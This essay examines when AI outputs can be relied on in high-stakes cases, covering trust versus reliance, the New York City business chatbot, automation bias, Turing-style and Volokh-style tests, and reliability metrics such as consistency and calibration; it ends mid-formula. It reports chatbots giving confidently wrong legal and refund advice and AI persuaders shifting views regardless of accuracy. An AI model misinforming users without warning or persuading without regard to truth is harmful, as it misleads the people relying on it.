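# When AI Outputs Can Be Relied On for High-Stakes Judgements

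## Deployment, reliability and delegation are three separate questions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that turn data into predictions, recommendations, text or actions. Doctors use them to read scans, lawyers to search case law, armed forces to identify possible targets, and public offices to answer questions and sort claims. A mistake can cause someone to lose their health, home, liberty or life, so anyone who acts on an output needs grounds for doing so. Debates about those grounds often confuse three questions: what a system is used for, how well it does that job, and whether a machine should make the final decision.

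### Terms

An output is whatever a system produces from an input, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a paragraph of legal advice or a command to an insulin pump. A judgement is a decision in an individual case, such as whether this patient needs surgery or whether this claimant qualifies for a benefit. A judgement is high-stakes if an error would cause harm that is serious or hard to undo. Severity and permanence do not always go together. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, lists them as separate features of a task. Under this framework, sending an email is irreversible even if the email is unimportant.

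Reliance means acting on an output, or believing it, without independently verifying it. A pharmacist who accepts a program's dosage figure without recalculating it relies on the program. Delegation also gives the system authority to decide, so the program's figure sets the dose without needing a pharmacist's agreement. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, which distinguishes it from dividing a job into parts.

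### Reliance and trust

People usually talk about trusting AI, but trust involves more than reliance. Writing on Oxford's practical ethics blog, Alberto Giubilini borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Holton. A climber near the top of a rock can grab a rope or take her partner's hand. She may think both equally likely to hold, but her attitude to them differs. If the rope gives way, she has had an accident, but if her partner offers a hand and then makes no effort to pull, the partner has betrayed her. For Holton, trusting someone includes being ready to feel betrayed by them, which makes sense only if they are responsible for their actions. Giubilini thinks tools can be more or less reliable but never trustworthy, and this applies to AI so long as it is a tool.

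Other philosophers use "trust" more widely. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, holds that a climber trusts her rope once she stops questioning its reliability. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), look for a middle position. They treat an AI system as part of the institution around it, and call it trustworthy if it is competent at its task, it responds to the morally important facts of the setting, and there is public evidence of both.

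None of these accounts removes the need to check a tool before relying on it. Trust in Nguyen's sense means no longer questioning the tool, so it is, if anything, the attitude to be wary of when the stakes are high. The narrower term "reliance" keeps attention on the evidence that the tool works. It also leaves the blame for a failure with the people who made or deployed the tool, who can bear it.

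### The three questions

1. What job does the system have? This is the question of deployment: the task, the users and the setting in which someone has put the system to work, whatever the evidence for it. Announcements, contracts and manuals answer it, together with observation of what people actually do, which may differ from the manual.
2. How well does it do that job? Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs in its conditions of use, and how bad its failures are. Only measurement can establish it.
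3. May it settle the matter? This is the question of delegation. It calls for moral and legal argument about who holds the authority, who answers for a mistake and what the person on the receiving end can demand.

New York City's chatbot for business owners had a clear purpose but poor reliability. In October 2023, the NYC Mayor's Office announced a pilot that would give owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including on complying with regulations and avoiding fines (*Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023). Mayor Eric Adams promised "accurate and correct information", according to Our Time Press (*Mayor Adams launches artificial intelligence to improve city services*). These statements show what the city wanted the chatbot to do, but they are not evidence that it could do it.

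The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), published five months after the launch, reported that the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two practices are illegal in the city, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances. A local housing expert called the worst of the answers "dangerously inaccurate". Relying on such answers could expose an owner to a penalty or lead a tenant to lose a home. The answers were also inconsistent. When a lawyer asked whether tenants may withhold rent if a landlord fails to make repairs, the chatbot flatly said no. Reporters later asked the same question in the same words and got very different responses, possibly because the city was changing the system at the time. Reporters and readers chose the questions,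 so the results do not yield an error rate, but they were enough to show that the promise of accuracy was false.

The city kept the chatbot on its official site (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, Associated Press, 2024), but added a warning against using its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters for The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. It stayed up for almost two more years. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars while looking for savings to close a budget gap. The city took it down by 4 February 2026. Evidence that the chatbot was unreliable had been public since March 2024, but that evidence alone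 did not end the deployment.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the chatbot among several systems that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. The paper treats reliability as independent of capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time.

On the third question, delegation, the city never gave the chatbot authority to decide anything. An owner who followed its advice and kept workers' tips would still have broken the law. A defender could therefore correctly say that the chatbot only gave information, but that doesn't address whether the information was reliable.

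Suppose a hospital runs a program that reads heart tracings on its own patients for a year, with no doctor seeing the results. The program misses fewer dangerous rhythms than the cardiologists on duty, raises no more false alarms, and does as well at night as by day. Although the test was sound, the hospital decides not to use the program because no insurer will pay for the readings. An outsider who knew only that the hospital does not use the program could conclude nothing about its accuracy.

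In another invented case, a program decides appeals over disability benefits. When senior judges rehear a sample of the appeals without knowing the earlier rulings, they agree with the program more often than with the single judges who used to decide them. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about whether the program should decide appeals, and more test cases would not change either side's mind. Claimants' lawyers argue that the law promises a hearing before a judge, who can consider an argument nobody foresaw and is accountable for the ruling. The agency replies that claimants used to wait fourteen months, and that a slow and less accurate hearing wrongs them too.

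Engineers make a similar distinction. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting, so a robot that can run a warehouse unattended does not automatically have permission to work unattended in a care home. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how much an agent does without its user. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a less capable one do a narrow task by itself.

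The three questions are still related. *ARC* also argues that the evidence required should rise with the degree of autonomy, and few people would defend handing a grave decision to a system that often gets it wrong. Reliability is usually necessary for delegation, but the benefits case shows that it is not sufficient.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

People confused these questions before chatbots existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people work with automated machinery such as aircraft systems, used four terms to classify how people deal with automation. Each term corresponds to a way of mistaking the answer to one of the three questions for the answer to another, though Parasuraman and Riley did not have these questions in mind.

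"Use" is a neutral term for an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. It describes deployment, and treating it as evidence of reliability is a mistake. Kevin Kim, the New York commissioner responsible for small businesses, came close to making this mistake in March 2024 when he told a panel that the chatbot "has garnered trust" and could serve people around the clock.

Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or can bias their decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. People who stop monitoring a machine because they believe it is reliable have in practice delegated the decision to it, without anyone having to argue that they should.

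Disuse means neglecting or underusing a system, and false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that one case in a thousand is dangerous, and that the alarm catches every dangerous case but also goes off in 1% of the harmless ones. A thousand cases then produce about eleven alarms, ten of them false, and staff learn to ignore them all. Although most of the alarms are false, staff may be wrong to dismiss them, since the system missed no dangerous case. Others are also mistaken if they take this neglect as proof that the system does not work. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits, but the rejection alone does not show how good the controllers were.

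Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator's role as a by-product of the machine. They treat the machine's ability to do something as an answer to all three questions, and nobody works out what the remaining people are there to decide. On its revised web page, New York instructed users to double-check every answer, so shopkeepers had to do the kind of searching that the city had built the system to spare them.

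### Advising, deciding with review, deciding alone

Authority comes in degrees. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies medical software by the role of its output in care, and 43 codes now carry one of these classifications, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The appendix's three "autonomous" levels correspond closely to three levels of authority.

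| Level of authority | Closest AMA level | If no clinician steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Level I: the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Nothing happens; a clinician must accept or reject the recommendation |
| Deciding with review | Level II: an action is pending, and a clinician has a reasonable chance to stop it first | The action goes ahead |
| Deciding alone | Level III: the software starts the action itself | The action continues; clinicians review performance, typically over several interventions |

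The AMA calls all three "autonomous" because in each the software reaches its interpretation without a clinician's help. The label therefore doesn't indicate who makes the decision, and the evidence needed depends on who does.

Tests of AI advice need to include the people who receive it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess at home. The chatbots, working alone from the full scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who mostly searched the internet or drew on what they knew. Users left out symptoms and often did not take up correct suggestions. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current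 systems. The gap between the chatbots' results alone and with users is the more durable finding, because results from exam questions and simulated patients did not predict it.

When a person reviews a system's decisions, the evidence has to cover the reviewer's ability to catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other evidence. The researchers simulated the AI and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the drop may be smaller in practice. The radiologists were taking advice rather than reviewing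 decisions, but a reviewer also has to notice when the machine has erred. *From model failure to system harm*, another 2026 paper, relays the argument that a clinician's presence is not enough unless they have the knowledge, time, authority and opportunity to intervene.

If a system decides alone, nobody corrects its errors before they take effect, so its own failures in real conditions are the main thing to measure. Results from the other levels of delegation cannot replace that measurement. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI usually beat people working alone but did slightly worse, on average, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Adding a reviewer can therefore make a good system's results worse, and a system that would do well alone can be a poor adviser.

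The formal level of delegation can also differ from the actual one. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) warns that in government, deference to a system is "delegation by another name". An official who approves every recommendation without reading the file has handed the decision to the system, even if the rules still assign it to the official. Authorities can also raise a system's level of delegation openly and in stages, as Utah has done with AI prescription renewals.

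### The criteria

Five criteria bear on whether anyone should act on an output in a high-stakes case:

- Someone must have measured the system's reliability in its conditions of use, which is more than an imitation test such as the Turing test can supply.
- The error rate must be low enough for the harm that an error would do.
- The person who acts should be able to check the output, or else needs stronger evidence about the system.
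- The way the system produces its output may matter as well as the result, though philosophers and engineers disagree about how much.
- Whoever or whatever settles the matter must have a rightful claim to do so.

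## Tests that judge a system only by its output

An outcome-only test scores what a system produces, not how it produces it. People often use such tests on each other. A driving examiner, for example, watches where the car goes and has no access to the learner's thoughts. Outcome-only tests suit AI because even the engineers who build a modern system often cannot say why it gave a particular answer, whereas an expert can usually compare the answer with a good one. The best-known example is the Turing test, although Alan Turing, the British mathematician who devised it, was trying to clarify a philosophical question, not to assess a machine for a particular job.

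### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who questions them by typed message and tries to decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's role. This is closer to the version people know today, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person.

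Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Typed conversation can cover almost any subject, from sonnets to chess, and it hides the machine's appearance and voice. Turing wanted to know whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well, and was not planning an experiment. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, took the game as a definition of their field's goal and never thought of holding contests. The businessman Hugh Loebner set up the first one in the early 1990s.

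Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. He meant this as a prediction about the end of the century, though many people have since treated the other 30% as a pass mark. His earlier comparison is more demanding than that, since it requires the machine to cause as many mistakes as a human player does.

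One of Turing's sample exchanges shows why winning the imitation game is poor evidence that a machine can be relied on. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about 30 seconds and replies 105,621, which is wrong by 100. People are slow at arithmetic and make mistakes, and Turing remarks that this would quickly give away a man pretending to be a machine. The delay and the error therefore help the player pass as human, but the answer is useless to someone who needs the correct total.

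### Programs that pass

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in the imitation game. Each interrogator held two five-minute text chats side by side, one with a person and one with a program, then judged which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Interrogators would pick a program indistinguishable from a person half the time. Some of the models were prompted to play a shy young person familiar with internet slang. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that, with that prompt, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without the character, they picked GPT-4.5 in 36% and LLaMa in 38%. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements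 back into questions, in 23%.

The character prompt changed GPT-4.5's manner but not its knowledge of medicine, law or arithmetic. That change alone doubled the model's score, from 36% to 73%. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't help anyone decide whether to act on a diagnosis from GPT-4.5.

The score also depends on the judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland, and attributes such results partly to the prompt and partly to how much the judges know about AI. Judges with strong inside knowledge of the subject could still guess wrong if their idea of what AI can do was outdated. A program that passes this year might therefore fail next year, once people have learned its habits, even if its answers are right just as often.

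Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks the Turing test misleads people on a large scale. In *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, published in Communications of the ACM, he calls language models "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to treat a program as though it understood them. He also complains that society is betting massively on human-level AI being close, largely because models can arguably pass the test. Philosophers still dispute whether passing shows intelligence, but someone deciding whether to rely on an output doesn't need to settle that dispute, since intelligent people are wrong about plenty of things.

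The game can expose a lack of expertise, because the interrogator may ask anything. If a cardiologist spent a whole day asking about heart tracings, a program that knew no cardiology would lose. But then an expert would be testing the program on the job itself, and there would be little reason to care whether it also seemed human.

### Volokh's test for lawyers and judges

The law professor Eugene Volokh drops the requirement that a system seem human but keeps the rest of the test. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) asks readers to suppose that a program could one day write legal arguments as well as a lawyer. He argues that there would then be little reason in principle to keep it from being a judge, provided that engineers could protect it against hacking. He bases this argument on four principles.

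Volokh starts with the rule that we should judge a system by its output, not its method. If a system diagnoses illness reliably enough, we should use it, whether or not we would call it intelligent. He imagines two AI judges. Judge Hal applies programmed rules of law. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents, which looks nothing like legal reasoning. Volokh would choose the judge whose opinions expert readers find more consistent with the law, and would give Hal no extra credit for applying legal rules.

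The second principle is to compare the system with the people it would replace. Volokh's Modified John Henry test is named after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average performers each carry out ten tasks, such as translating ten passages. If there is no objective way to measure the results, a panel of experts rates them without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. John Henry beat the drill, but Volokh points out that this hardly mattered because the railway could not hire a whole team of workers as good as him.

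The relevant average depends on the job, so an AI candidate for the US Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges. His simplest example is court interpreters, who are expensive and often scarce. He cites a study of medical interpreting in which even professionals had an error rate of 25%. If a program made fewer and milder errors than a court's interpreters, rejecting it would leave defendants worse off.

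Volokh's third principle is to judge legal opinions by whether they persuade. Lawyers disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, and one lawyer may think several answers to the same question defensible, so the panel has no agreed answer to check an opinion against. Each member can still report whether an opinion persuaded them that its result was right. A reader who admires an opinion's craft but rejects its conclusion does not count as persuaded. The program uses the same measure to decide a case. For each result *r* open to the court, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M(r)*, and estimates how persuasive that opinion is, *P(M(r))*. It then rules for the result with the highest *P(M(r))*.

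Volokh expects that nobody would accept an AI judge's rulings without reasons, so the AI would also have to provide them. People accept a one-line order from a human judge partly because they trust the judge's character and oath. A program has neither, so it can offer only a written justification. Volokh does not require the justification to describe accurately how the program reached its result, and he doubts that human judges can reliably give such an account either. The panel assesses the reasons along with the rest of the output.

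Volokh would test a fact-finding program for accuracy rather than persuasiveness, because whether a witness lied has a true answer. The program would be given recorded testimony, documents and summaries of forensic evidence from cases in which the testers know the truth, perhaps because irrefutable evidence turned up later or because they have held some evidence back. Some of the witnesses would be lying, some telling the truth and some mistaken. To pass, the program would have to find the truth at least as well as experienced human judges do.

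He concedes that many real disputes have no sure answer, but asks why anyone should trust the program less than a human on those disputes if it did as well as a human on the ones that do. One reason is that two fact-finders can score equally on one set of cases and fail in different ways on another. The program might have learned to spot the kind of lie that later evidence tends to expose, but not the kind that nobody ever uncovers.

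The last principle is to promote AI from assistant to judge in stages. Courts would start with AI interpreters, lawyers would use programs that write briefs, and judges would then get AI staff attorneys to draft opinions for them to edit. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts, and the opinions also passed the panel's test, the program could become the judge. Law firms do something similar when they make an associate a partner after an overall evaluation and stop checking each piece of work. Businesses could agree to try AI arbitrators long before anyone had to accept an AI judge, and Volokh thinks the change would mostly require constitutional amendments. He also answers several moral objections, including that a program cannot be compassionate, but these concern whether judging should be delegated to a program at all, which a test score cannot settle.

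The human baseline is the most useful part of these tests, because a list of an AI system's mistakes proves little without a count of the mistakes made by the people now doing the job. Blind rating also matters, since a panel that doesn't know which opinions came from a machine can't mark them up or down for that reason.

### The Remote Labor Index

One benchmark already in use resembles Volokh's test but uses freelance work instead of legal opinions. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators judge only whether the agent's finished files are at least as good as the professional's, not how the agent produced them. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported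 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21% each.

If evaluators compared two equally good freelancers project by project, each would be rated at least as good as the other in half the projects or more, since a tie counts in favour of both. A score of 41.3% is therefore a little short of Volokh's standard of matching the professionals, though thirteen months earlier no agent was close to meeting it.

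The index gives a good idea of how often an agent can finish a job that somebody would pay for. Its headline score is less informative about failures, because a slightly clumsy floor plan and a file that won't open both count as zero. That is tolerable for most freelance work, where the client can check the result and send it back, but a patient who has swallowed the wrong dose has no chance to reject it. Before using an agent that failed 59% of its jobs, a hospital would need to know what went wrong in them and whether its staff would notice.

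### Rare but serious errors

A small test can miss rare but serious mistakes. Suppose a program writes better than the average lawyer but makes a grave mistake in 5% of its opinions, such as relying on a repealed law. If the mistakes are independent, a panel that reviews ten opinions has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing none. A court that then used the program in 2,000 cases a year would get about 100 grave mistakes a year.

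Even if a mistake does turn up, the program may still outscore careful but unexceptional lawyers. If the panel averages its ratings, nine excellent opinions can make up for one terrible one.

Volokh answers this well. His ten tasks are only an illustration, and a developer can afford a long test because one test serves every later customer. In a footnote on interpreters, he adds that a program's mistakes should be no more serious than human ones, as well as no more frequent. Translating "I didn't do it" as "I did it" is far worse than a clumsy phrase, so he suggests weighting mistakes by their seriousness. The number of test cases and the weights both depend on the stakes. If human lawyers also cite repealed laws in 5% of their opinions, the program is no worse than they are in this respect.

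His promotion route would provide even more evidence, since an AI staff attorney could draft thousands of opinions under a judge's supervision before it decided anything. But the judge may be prone to automation bias, as even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were. A judge who has approved five hundred sound drafts is unlikely to look up every citation in the next one. If judges almost never revise the drafts, the reason may be that the drafts contain few errors or that the judges do little checking. A court could find out which by having other judges decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the drafts.

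### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers write out in advance every sensible conversation of a given length. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends back the next line. It would pass any test no longer than the stored conversations, although the programmers have done all the thinking. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

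The table would be enormous. Suppose the interrogator has only ten sensible things to type at each turn. The machine then needs ten replies ready for the first turn, a hundred for the second, and 10 to the power *n* for turn *n*. For the fiftieth turn it needs 10<sup>50</sup> replies, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Stuart Shieber used this growth to defend the Turing test in 2007, in work that *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) names as the closest precedent for its mathematical treatment. Shieber treats the test as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions. No machine small enough to exist could hold the whole table for a long conversation, so a machine that passes a long enough test must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations.

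A system that looks up its answers can still be trustworthy. A pharmacist can safely use a printed table of drug interactions if the table is correct and includes the patient's drugs. Lookup becomes dangerous when a test covers only questions whose answers the system has stored. Published exam questions can end up in a model's training text, for example, and the model may then do well on those questions but badly on new ones.

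The organisers of a Modified John Henry test can guard against this by keeping the test cases secret and drawing them at random from the cases the court hears. A system could then succeed by lookup only if it had stored good answers to most of the court's cases, and in that case the lookup would do no harm. This protection lasts as long as new cases resemble the old ones. A new statute or legal argument can fall outside what the system has stored, and the panel's earlier ratings would not reveal this.

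### Persuasion without accuracy

Volokh's reliance on persuasion is now the weakest part of his proposal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters shifted people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

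In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI model raised it by 21.3.

The models seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words per message, written almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they only tied with the debaters, who by then had spent two sessions training against the AI. The more checkable claims a conversation contained, the more people's views shifted, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. Participants could hardly tell whether they were. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was 0.05, close to zero.

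A panel's report that an opinion persuaded it is therefore weaker evidence that the opinion is correct than it seemed in 2019. The way Volokh's program would choose its rulings makes the problem worse. It would write the most persuasive opinion it can for every possible result, and a program very good at this might persuade the panel to accept any of them.

Volokh foresaw part of this worry. His panel would consist of retired judges, who have spent decades resisting skilled advocates, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues recruited members of the public for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The judges would also read finished opinions and have time to look up each case cited. A court could borrow a remedy from the experiments and impose the same word limit on human and AI opinions. Volokh argues that where no answer key exists, the best anyone can do is choose evaluators they trust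 and see who persuades those evaluators, whether the judges being tested are human or AI.

These replies are reasonable, and a court could test them. It could ask the program to write the best opinion it can for each side of the same case, then show one opinion to half the panel and the other to the rest. If both halves were convinced, their agreement would reflect the program's skill as a writer, and the court would learn nothing from it about the law.

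Some legal questions also have settled answers, such as whether a claimant missed a deadline fixed by statute. The court could give the panel some opinions that get these questions wrong, without saying which, and count how many the panel accepts. Volokh already uses known answers to test fact-finding, and tests of legal judgment should use them too where they exist. Persuasion would then be the test only for questions on which competent judges disagree.

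### Diversity, partnership and systemicity

In "The next Turing tests" (*Science*, August 2026), José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five colleagues proposed a replacement for the whole approach. They accept that researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but object that its aim of matching a human survives in current talk of general intelligence and superintelligence. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, sets out the three standpoints from which they would evaluate AI.

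Diversity concerns whether a system has the right profile of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. On this view, ability does not lie on a single scale that runs up to human level and beyond. A legal program might draft documents very well but be very bad at judging witnesses. One overall score would hide this difference, but a profile would show which tasks the program should and shouldn't be given.

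Partnership is about whether the system supports the thinking of the people who work with it, or leads them to overrely on it and lose their skills. Volokh himself raises a version of this problem in a footnote, where he writes that if AI replaced all the junior lawyers, some decades later there might be no experienced human lawyers left to edit the AI's work. A test that compares the program with today's average lawyer cannot detect this harm, because it is a later decline in the average lawyer's skill.

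Systemicity is about whether using the system benefits society overall, including people other than the user. Suppose an AI judge makes as many mistakes as the average human judge, and so passes the Modified John Henry test. Human judges make different mistakes from one another, so a litigant who loses before one may win on appeal before others. If the same program hears every case and every appeal, it may repeat a mistake throughout the country, and nobody would be in a position to correct it.

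The *Science* authors want developers to look for such effects before deployment by running systems in simulated scenarios, according to Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA*. Hernández-Orallo told the Spanish news agency that the key question is whether society will be better off after adopting a given AI. King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight* reports a consensus at a Cambridge conference on the same theme that Turing's test has become a limiting metaphor. It also calls for tests of how systems learn and reason, as well as of how they affect people.

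Apart from that call to look at reasoning, the proposal still tests systems by their outcomes. It widens the outcome from a single output to a role, a working relationship and a society, and each step makes the outcome harder to measure. People disagree about whether society is better off at least as much as lawyers disagree about whether a ruling is correct, so a test of systemicity would face the difficulty that led Volokh to settle for persuasion as the test. Simulations can also mislead, as the simulated patients did in the study by Bean and colleagues.

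Partnership and diversity are easier to address. The same study already measured one side of partnership by including a control group. A court that ran Volokh's test could get a basic profile from the same panel ratings by reporting them separately for each type of case.

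## How reliability is measured and how it differs from capability

A separate score for each type of case shows where a system does well. It doesn't show whether the system would get the same case right twice, or whether anyone could have seen its mistakes coming. Rabanser and colleagues, a group of computer scientists at Princeton, set out to measure these things for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

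- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task in the same conditions.
- Robustness: the agent keeps working when someone rewords a request or a tool briefly fails.
- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- Safety: the agent breaks few rules, and does little damage when it does break one.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can yet apply that definition to agents. An agent may receive almost any request, so there is no fixed list of requests to test. Failure is also hard to define, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. They offer their measures as a substitute until those problems are solved.

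### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose a hospital tests two agents that sort referral letters into urgent and routine. Each is right 80% of the time. Agent A is always right about the same 80% of the letters and always wrong about the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of being right about each letter.

To measure outcome consistency, experimenters run an agent several times on each task and work out *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The agent's consistency is the average over all tasks of

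(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half of them succeed. Agent A scores 1 on every letter, including the ones it gets wrong. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

Agent A is easier to rely on if the hospital can find out what its failures have in common. If they all involve handwritten letters, staff can sort those themselves and leave the typed ones to the agent, which will then make no mistakes. No such rule would help with Agent B, because if it sorts a letter wrongly once, it will probably sort it correctly the next time. Its faults are also harder to repair, since an engineer who reruns a failed case will usually see it succeed.

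Agent B has one advantage. If its errors are independent from run to run, the hospital can run it five times on each letter and take the majority answer, which will be right 94% of the time. Running Agent A five times doesn't improve its accuracy, and staff who see five identical wrong answers may take the agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, because an agent can also score high by failing consistently. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online companion to the paper, lists an agent that is right only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents.

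Repeated runs also help to separate capability from reliability. Take an agent with a 90% chance of success on every run, and run it five times:

- The chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%.
- The chance that it succeeds every time is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Pass@k is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in *k* runs, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds every time. A mathematician who can check five attempted proofs needs only one to work, but a pharmacy that fills the same prescription every month needs every run to succeed. An agent that always succeeded on the same 90% of tasks and always failed the rest would score 90% on both measures, so a wide gap between them is a sign of inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues think that repeating questions would have exposed inconsistency in New York's business chatbot before its release.

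The formula above replaces a faulty one from the paper's first draft that gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's post about that draft, *New Paper*, reported consistency scores between 30% and 75%. Those scores are in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, so they aren't comparable with the current ones.

The corrected formula has its own bias, scoring agents too high when there are few runs. Five tosses of a fair coin can't split evenly, and sometimes they all land the same way. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, and Agent B would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

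### Reworded requests and failing tools

Prompt robustness compares an agent's accuracy on the original requests with its accuracy on rewordings that mean the same thing:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded requests ÷ accuracy on original requests

The score can't go above 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users phrase things differently scores 0.75. Dividing by the original accuracy means that weak performance alone doesn't lower the score. Rabanser and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for tools that fail and for data in a new format, such as a date written as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15".

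Because the ratio compares totals, it can miss changes in individual cases. Suppose rewording a hundred requests leads an agent to get ten right that it previously got wrong, and ten wrong that it previously got right. The ratio is still a perfect 1, even though twenty requests received a different answer.

### Confidence as a warning

Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot gave no sign that its answer might be wrong. The customer bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline then refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

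A stated level of confidence could provide such a warning, but only if it means something. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. To measure it, experimenters sort the answers into bands by confidence. In each band *b* they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and weight it by the band's share of all *N* answers:

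calibration error = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |share right<sub>b</sub> − average confidence<sub>b</sub>|

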